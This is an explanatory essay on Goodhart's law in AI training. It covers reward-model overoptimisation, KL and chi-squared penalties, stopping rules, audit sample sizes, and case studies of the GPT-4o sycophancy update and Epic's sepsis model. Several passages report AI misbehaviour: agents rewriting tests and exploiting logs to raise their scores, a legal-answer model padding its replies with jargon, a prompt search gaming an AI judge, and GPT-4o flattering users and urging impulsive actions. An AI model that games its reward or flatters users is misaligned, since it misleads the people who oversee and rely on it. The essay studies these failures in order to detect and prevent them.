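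However, an omitted feature at its floor isn't always bad for the goal. Suppose two features, x and y, cannot add up to more than 5, the goal is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Optimising the proxy drives x to its floor of zero, but this also maximises the goal, because a unit of y adds twice as much to it as a unit of x.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition called *compactness* to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. For any level of the goal, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that trading one feature for another indefinitely will eventually push the goal below that level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when incomplete proxies can do unlimited damage. Optimisation will then push the goal below any given level if the lower limit on an omitted feature is low enough.

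The philosopher Sven Neth argues that this is the wrong condition. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example in which the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Suppose the search starts at (3, 3). That state uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, so x can grow at first without reducing y. Once all 20 units are in use, increasing x requires reducing y, and each additional unit of x requires a larger reduction.

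| x | y | Goal (x + y) | y lost per extra unit of x, from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | no y left |

The goal rises from 6 to about 6.58 and then falls to 4.25. If the search starts at (2, 2) instead, the goal rises from 4 to 6 and falls to the same 4.25, ending slightly above where it began. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak a condition to show whether the goal will end below its starting value. It guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and here the floor at zero stops the fall.

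Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it rules out any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that maps every value to between 0 and 1. The new goal ranks states in the same order, and optimising the proxy from (3, 3) still makes things worse, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy then always misses the best state. This condition holds in the example from either starting point, because the best state is about (3.32, 3.32). *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Full optimisation is then worse than doing nothing.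 This condition holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

Managers can ask the same question about a real system. If the help desk's assistant stopped reporting bugs to the engineers altogether, could any drop in second contacts make up for it? If not, there is a level of optimisation pressure at which the company would be better off leaving the assistant as it was. That level can't be worked out from the theorem, which only describes where the search ends. Neth acknowledges that predicting failure in the short run would take stronger assumptions about the path of the search.

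### Why the trouble starts at a limit

In the table, the goal rises until the search runs out of spare resources. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, find the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. They treat each behaviour as a point, set by how often the program takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through that shape.

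If the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. Eventually the search hits a face of the shape and has to turn to move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the goal. The same risk arises each time the search hits another face and turns again.

Karwowski and colleagues used small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, to measure how often optimising a proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. They drew a true reward at random and made proxies by mixing it with a second random reward. The pattern appeared in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Because the rewards were random and the worlds were simple, this is weak evidence of how often commercial products fail.

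### Measuring the peak with reward models

To find the point where a language model's answers stop improving, researchers need to measure repeatedly how well the answers meet the goal as optimisation increases. Asking people each time is expensive, so in 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

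The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

They used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* to measure how far either method had moved the model's behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, averaged over the new model's answers. If the old model gave a certain answer once in a hundred times and the new one always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is strictly speaking an upper bound.

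Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a is the initial benefit of optimising and b is how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that benefit. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n behaves as follows.

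| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The top of this curve is quite flat. Ten samples give 83% of the available gain, and the next 140 add only the remaining 17%. A developer who isn't sure where the peak is can therefore stop well short of it and lose little of the gain.

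Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the curve's prediction held. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

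Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also far more to make them worse. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements standing in for the goal, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well as the curve, so the data do not single out one formula. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

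These curves don't always hold, because their shape depends on the kind of error in the proxy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer exactly five points too high. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. Other errors can make performance on the goal fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

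The gold-model experiments also have two gaps. The gold model is not a person, so the results leave out any difference between what judges choose and what people really want. The second gap is that the models were too weak to manipulate their own scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewritten tests and exploited logs among the ways AI agents now get high scores. A curve fitted to a model's behaviour before it starts editing the tests will not predict what happens afterwards.

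### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data helped, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They then prove that the average gain over the original model cannot exceed

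σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two upper limits on the gain. The first arises because choosing answers much better than average means shifting probability towards rare ones, and a KL divergence of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The second arises because M comparisons can cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other answer, so they can at most use the data to identify the best of those 2pM.

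Suppose p is 1%. With 1,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is about 3, so raising the KL limit above 3 cannot increase the maximum gain and may let the model exploit errors in the reward model. With a million comparisons, a thousand times as many, the useful limit is only about three times as high, at about 9.9, and the maximum gain rises from about 2.5σ to 4.4σ.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score at each size, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The best score rose in line with the square root of log M, and the fit explained roughly 95% to 99% of the variation. It fitted much better than a straight line in M or in the square root of M, though for the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted equally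 well.

In these experiments, Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected answers that a fixed model had already written. They left training by reinforcement learning and the use of human judges to future work. Their advice is still useful because it tells teams to check, before optimising harder, whether they have collected enough new comparisons to justify it.

### Penalising distance from the original model

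The usual way to enforce such a limit is a *KL penalty*. As Wang and colleagues write it, training maximises

average reward-model score − β × KL divergence

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If one answer scores two points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by 7.4 when β = 1 and by 55 when β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

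In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no more than early stopping would have. At a given KL divergence, models trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. The researchers caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

The penalty can also fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some models can then reach any score while being no more useful than the original. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the model as useful as desired.

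Suppose, for example, that only one answer in s³ scores s or more. Most scores are then just above 1, but one answer in a billion billion scores a million or more because the reward model has badly misjudged it. Suppose training then makes the model give such an answer once in every 10,000 replies and otherwise behave as before. Its average score rises by about 100, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.003, and the other 9,999 replies are no better than they were. If scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 100 would require a KL divergence of at least 5,000, which the penalty would easily prevent.

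Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This is reassuring about those models, but future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. For example, if a help desk rewarded its assistant for the money saved on each ticket, one mistyped invoice might add more to the reward than all the other tickets together.

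KL divergence also measures how much a model's behaviour has changed, not whether the change was bad. Wahi observes that a model can change a lot in ways its evaluator scores accurately, or do a lot of damage with a small change that exploits an evaluator error close to the model's original behaviour.

A penalty in training also has no effect on optimisation that happens outside training. Wahi reports that in one production system, an automated search rewrote a model's instructions. One rewrite raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model had adopted words that the judge tended to approve. The model was no more precise at identifying defects. At the help desk, adding one line telling customers that a reply will send them to the back of the queue would immediately reduce second contacts. No amount of caution in training would stop someone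 from choosing that line for its effect on the score.

### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit optimisation is to check how well the system meets the actual goal and stop when it starts to do worse. The engineers could save a copy of the assistant at regular intervals, phone a random sample of the customers each copy has served, and release the copy whose customers most often have working products.

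Neth favours this approach, but it depends on people being able to tell whether things are getting better. Effects may appear late, and an apparent change may have another cause, such as a faulty product update in the same week. Sample size is a more ordinary problem. If about 60% of customers have a working product, a sample of 100 calls estimates that share with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse but far too imprecise to find the exact peak. When the curve is as flat as the one in the best-of-n table, it is sensible to stop at the first copy that achieves most of the gain, without waiting for clear evidence of a decline.

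Karwowski and colleagues offer a stopping rule that needs only an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's, so the developer doesn't have to measure the goal during training. As the search runs into more constraints, each unit of change in behaviour raises the proxy by less. The rule is to stop when that gain, as a fraction of its greatest possible value, falls below sin θ.

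The reason is that a step more than 90 degrees away from the goal makes things worse. Suppose θ is 30 degrees, so sin θ is 0.5. A step that yields 0.4 of the maximum points about 66 degrees away from the proxy. The goal could be 30 degrees further away, which would put the step 96 degrees from the goal. A step that yields 0.6 is at most 83 degrees from the goal, so it is still safe.

The rule works well in Neth's example. The angle between the proxy x and the goal x + y is 45 degrees, so the threshold is sin 45°, or about 0.71. From (3, 3), each unit of movement at first yields a full unit of x. At (3.58, 3) the search reaches the resource limit and the yield drops to 0.55, so the rule stops the search there, at the highest goal value in the table. But if the developer had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.17, and the search would have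 continued to about (4.09, 1.58), where the goal is 5.67, below its starting value of 6.

In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the rule prevented every rise-and-fall when they supplied the correct angle. But because the rule guards against the worst goal that the angle allows, it often stopped optimisation while the true goal was still improving, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It is therefore best suited to systems where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement. It also requires an estimate of how often the system takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of resources for large systems.

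### Using several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and trust a high score only when the models agree. If three models score an answer 8, 8 and 2, for example, a cautious developer might use the 2. An ensemble helps when the models have different flaws, because an answer that exploits a flaw in one model is unlikely to get a high score from the others.

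Using several reward models does not help when they all make the same mistake. Models trained on the same data may all reward length, for example, and will then all give a high score to a long, useless answer. Neth makes the more general point that adding proxies does not help with a feature that none of them measures.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained a language model against a small reward model and used a much larger one to represent the goal. The ensemble improved only slightly on the original model's true score. This was one setting, tested by researchers with a rival method, so it does not show that ensembles are useless. They suggest using an ensemble or similar method to supply a better proxy for their own method to optimise.

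### Planning for the worst goal that fits the data

That rival method builds on work by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. In their setup, a developer has an existing system, called the *reference policy*, and a proxy that has a positive correlation r with the goal on that system's behaviour. Before optimising, the developer doesn't know how the proxy and the goal relate on other behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a system that does worse on the goal than the reference policy.

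Their remedy, as Liu and colleagues describe it, also penalises distance from the original behaviour, but measures it with the square root of the *chi-squared divergence*. This divergence is calculated by dividing how often the new system takes each action by how often the old one took it, averaging the squares of these ratios over the old system's behaviour, and subtracting one. The squaring makes the penalty very large when the new system moves towards actions that the old one hardly ever took. In the example with the wildly misjudged answers, the KL divergence was about 0.003 but the square root of the chi-squared divergence was about 100,000, so this penalty would have blocked a change that a KL penalty let through.

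Liu and colleagues go further and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst goal that still has correlation r with the proxy. With the proxy and the goal both measured in standard deviations on the reference policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared divergence − proxy gain²)

If r is 0.8, a modest change that gains 1 on the proxy, with a chi-squared divergence of 2, has a true gain guaranteed to be at least 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. Optimising harder might double the proxy gain to 2 and raise the divergence to 12. The guaranteed minimum would then be 1.6 − 1.7, or about −0.1, so the developer could no longer rule out a loss. The actual result could still be excellent, but the developer can't establish that in advance from measurements of the old system's behaviour.

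Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments, including simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar management. It beat the earlier method on worst-case reward, which it was designed to optimise, and stayed competitive on the true reward. They also found that, in some environments, systems trained with the earlier method still entered situations that the reference policy had never visited, which the guarantee does not cover. This happened because the component that estimates the divergence had not trained for long enough, and training it for longer reduced the problem.

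Liu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to select the best value of r. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar.

A company could estimate r by auditing cases that its current system has handled. For the help desk, this would give an r of only 0.10, the correlation across individual customers between avoiding a second contact and having a working product. The guaranteed gain from the modest change above would then be about −0.9, and the method would keep the assistant almost exactly as it is. But across past experiments, the same measure had a correlation of 0.93 with the goal, so a cautious team that relied on r alone would reject changes that its own experiments support.

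## Noticing failure in use and finding its cause

The help desk's managers may choose a sensible criterion, stop the tuning early and still be wrong. Customers and products change, and people learn how the assistant works. After release, the managers need to know whether the assistant is still fixing problems, and they can't learn this from the figures they check every morning.

### Why the dashboard looks fine

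The help desk's dashboard correctly showed closures rising in autumn, but engineers had tuned the assistant to raise closures, so they would have risen whether or not the assistant was fixing more problems. A chart of the criterion can reveal an outage or a botched update but not proxy failure, because the criterion by definition keeps improving during proxy failure, whichever of the four variants of Goodhart's law is responsible.

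Another chart doesn't help detect failure if it depends on the same things as the criterion. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, but accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving a usable answer. Its replies grew until they hit the length limit, and the final line with the "yes" or "no" was usually missing.

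As a warning sign, the researchers also tracked how lawyerly each reply looked, using a score calculated from the same three features as the reward. After training, nearly every reply scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. This was one small training run, and a longer limit might have improved some of the answers, but the warning score would still have been flawed because it measured the same features as the reward.

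*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes the general condition in which a system is failing while every measurement its owners have installed looks normal. Sometimes a suitable measurement exists but nobody has installed it, and sometimes no available signal could reveal the failure. The help desk could detect its failure with a phone call, but for data recovery, a call this week would miss damage that only shows up months later. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, but one person assembled the dataset from cases that had already become public, so it is poor evidence of how common silent failures are.

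### What an audit costs

The most direct remedy is to phone a fresh audit sample of customers every month. The sample has to include customers whose tickets the assistant closed by itself, since those tickets contained the undetected failures. The callers shouldn't know how the assistant scored each case. The engineers mustn't tune the assistant on the answers, or the audit becomes part of the criterion it is optimised for.

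How many calls this takes depends on how small a decline the managers want to catch. For a change in the share of good outcomes from p₁ to p₂, the number of cases in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size if it has happened (80% power). For a fall from 80% to 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 checked cases in each period.

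| Fall in good outcomes | Cases to check in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | about 30 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 77.5% | about 4,200 |

Detecting a decline half as large takes roughly four times as many calls. At ten minutes a call, 1,090 calls take about 180 hours, which may be more time than a small company wants to give to an audit every month. But the help desk's own failure was in the top row. Among customers whose tickets the assistant had closed, the share with a working product fell from 90% (630 of 700) to 60% (540 of 900), and about 30 calls in each season would probably have revealed the drop. A company that doesn't have time for a large audit should still run a small one.

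A long record reduces the number of calls an audit needs. If years of calls have already established the 80% rate almost exactly, only the new period adds noise, and about 530 calls are enough to detect a fall to 75%. To detect the same decline in one group, such as customers who write in a second language, staff need 1,090 cases from that group in each period. Mistakes by the people judging the cases also increase the number needed. If they misjudge one case in ten in either direction, a true fall from 80% to 75% looks like a fall from 74% to 70%, and the number needed in each period rises to about 1,970. The same applies if a company uses another AI model as the judge to save money.

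Customers who never pick up are a harder problem, because calling more people doesn't make them answer. Staff can choose a few dozen of them at random and try much harder to reach them, to see whether their results differ from those of customers who answer. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level produce an average of 0.6 a year even if nothing changes, although half of those are apparent improvements. It is therefore sensible to repeat the audit on a fresh sample before doing anything drastic.

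### Comparison groups, complaints and late outcomes

An audit can show that results have got worse, but the assistant may not be the cause. To find out, the company can leave a random 5% of customers on last year's version for as long as possible. Suppose the share of working products falls from 80% to 75% among customers with the new assistant, and from 80% to 76% among those with the old one. Then most of the decline has another cause, such as a faulty product update. Google's advertising experiments relied on a similar group.

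Members of the comparison group miss any real improvements, and their old version gradually goes out of date. If it lacks information about this year's products, the comparison makes the new version look better than it is. The group also needs its own audit, because its closure rate is no more reliable than any other group's.

Complaints cost nothing to collect, usually arrive first, and can describe a fault that nobody had thought to measure. But the number of complaints is almost useless for estimating how often a system fails, because it depends on how easy it is to complain and on who bothers. A user who enjoys being flattered, for example, won't complain about it. A cluster of complaints is best used to decide what to audit next.

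Other evidence, such as refunds, cancellations and repairs that fail months afterwards, arrives late. Suppose 4% of fixes fail in the first month, 3% in the second and 3% in the third. By early December, about 10% of September's fixes will have failed, but only 4% of November's. A chart of failures by month would appear to show a large improvement even though nothing had changed. The company should compare each month's tickets at the same age, for example 30 days after closure and again at 90 days.

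### Correlating the proxy with the audited goal

If staff record both the proxy and the true result for every audited case, they can also check whether the two still go together. Over the last W audited cases, with pᵢ as the proxy score of case i and gᵢ as its result on the goal, the rolling correlation is

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) ÷ √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²]

where p̄ and ḡ are the averages over the same W cases. Sahoo and Shenk use this as a monitor and expect a value near 1 when the proxy is healthy, drifting to 0 or below when it is not. In their legal experiment it hovered near zero and ended at −0.02 while the reward climbed. It exposed a proxy that had little to do with correctness, and no moment when a good proxy went bad.

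Most useful proxies won't have a correlation near 1. The help desk's second-contact measure correlated only weakly with working products across customers, yet it was a good guide to which changes helped. A change in the correlation is therefore a better warning sign than a low correlation. But changes are hard to detect in small windows. Sahoo and Shenk used W = 128, and with that many independent cases, a true correlation of zero can produce readings anywhere between about −0.17 and 0.17. Narrowing that range to ±0.05 takes more than 1,500 cases.

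The correlation also misses any shift that affects every case equally, because the formula subtracts the averages. If every score rises by two points and every customer's result gets two points worse, r stays the same, so the managers need to plot the two averages as well. Sahoo and Shenk do something similar by subtracting the rescaled gain on the goal from the gain on the proxy. They set the scale using the first tenth of training, assuming that proxy and goal moved together then. That assumption is doubtful for a run in which the two were barely related.

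### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a fuller explanation. The company trains its updates on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each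 change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made things worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings were to blame.

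Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, and found no serious concern. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions and launched the model.

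The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up would do well on those ratings, however it earned them. Only the experts were looking at something the training hadn't directly rewarded.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday, four days after the first users got the update, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Such a fast rollback was possible because OpenAI still had the old model ready to run.

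Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Weighing long-term satisfaction may help, but a person can be satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that agrees with them.

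Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix. OpenAI's accounts can't be used to test this opinion, because neither gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the update. Such a rate isn't difficult to measure, even without user ratings. A tester could show the model each of several bad business plans twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and count how often the verdict is better when the user is the author.

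### The Epic sepsis model

ChatGPT's fault became obvious in days because millions of people could read its answers, but a fault in a hospital's prediction software can go unnoticed for much longer. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model to warn staff which patients were about to develop sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

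Epic claimed an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63.

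Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 cases. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Even when an alert was correct, doctors had usually acted already. Only 183 of these alerts concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic's spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the analysis didn't account for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that Michigan had set a low alert threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms but missed even more cases. But the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the low threshold can't explain the AUC of 0.63.

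The label explains more of it. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, partly from signs the doctors already had. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

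In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much this mattered. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they kept the model and patients the same and changed only which predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
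| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors were treating it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Doctors ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria in 85% of sepsis cases. Once those orders are in the records, a model can base its prediction on what the doctors already suspect. Some of the drop may instead occur because early predictions have fewer test results to work with. Still, the model did slightly worse than chance before anyone had acted, which is when a warning is most useful.

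Epic released a second version in 2022, with a new type of model that each hospital can train on its own records. It also replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. The largest outside test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly double the old version's share.

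The revision improved performance, but by how much depends on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of scores at Mass General Brigham with three official definitions and found AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The number of patients with sepsis was 2,366 under one definition and 5,832 under another.

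A bigger gap appears when researchers judge every prediction separately instead of taking each patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, with 24 false alerts for every true one. One reason the per-patient AUC was higher is that patients without sepsis typically left within hours, which gave them little time to trigger a false alarm, while those with sepsis stayed for days.

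Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later alert that mattered. Their study is a preprint and tested the version not trained on hospitals' own records. Wong and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for locally trained versions without muting.

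Sepsis-3 may itself mark the onset of sepsis late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the typical correct warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before onset, depending on the health system, and less than 7 hours before at two of the four systems. Eight cases are too few for a firm comparison, but many "early" warnings may arrive after a good doctor would have acted.

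Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the alerts reduced deaths, and an AUC can't be used to tell whether they did. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations were using the improved version and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Finding the cause

A decline seen in an audit can have several causes that look the same on a chart. The checks below are ordered roughly from the easiest to the most disruptive.

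| Check | Telling observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a fresh random sample from the same period | The decline disappears | Noise |
| Compare similar cases with each other, then look at the comparison group | Each kind of case does as well as before, but the mix is different | Changed population |
| Compare proxy and goal on cases from before the system was in use | The two already disagreed | Bad label |
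| Compare places where people gain from a high score with places where they don't | The proxy has come loose only where people gain from it | Gaming by people |
| Switch the system off for some cases, chosen at random | The recorded outcomes change, though an independent measure of them doesn't | A system that alters its own data |

Noise is the first explanation to check because it is so common. With 200 calls in each period, a fall from 80% to 75% could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about eight points either way. The Michigan result covered 38,455 stays, and its AUC of 0.63 had a margin of about 0.01, so chance can't explain the drop from 0.76.

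A change in the population can make a system appear to be getting worse when nothing has gone wrong with it. With the help desk's spring mix of 640 easy tickets in every 1,000, fixing 95% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones gives 82.4% overall. If a new product brings in more hard problems and the split becomes 500 to 500, the figure drops to 77.5%, though customers with either kind of problem do as well as before. Patient mix had a similar effect on Epic's original model. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

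Kamran and colleagues' table tests the label almost in isolation, since the patients and the scores were the same in every row. However, a label can pass this check and fail later because tuning improves results on the label without improving what it is meant to measure, as happened with closures. To see whether tuning caused the failure, engineers can run saved copies of the assistant on one fixed set of tickets. If each later copy closes more of them but fixes fewer, the cause is a change in the assistant rather than in the customers.

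When people game a measure, signs of it tend to appear in the data soon after a bonus or penalty is introduced, and results tend to bunch at the target. If a helpline pays its agents to finish calls within six minutes, suspiciously many calls will end at five minutes fifty. A measure the agents don't know about, such as whether the customer rings back, won't improve along with the official one. Managers can test further for gaming by removing the bonus in a few randomly chosen teams and checking whether the bunching stops there.

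The hardest cause to spot is a system that influences the data used to judge it. Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen from records of past crimes, and police use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but by chance the police recorded 52 offences in one and 48 in the other. The software sends eight of the ten patrols to the district with 52. If each patrol records ten offences wherever it goes, next month's records show 80 offences in that district and 20 in the other. The forecast looks excellent, and retraining on the new records would make the software predict a wider gap between the districts. Real records also include crimes that the public reports, which weakens this feedback but may not eliminate it.

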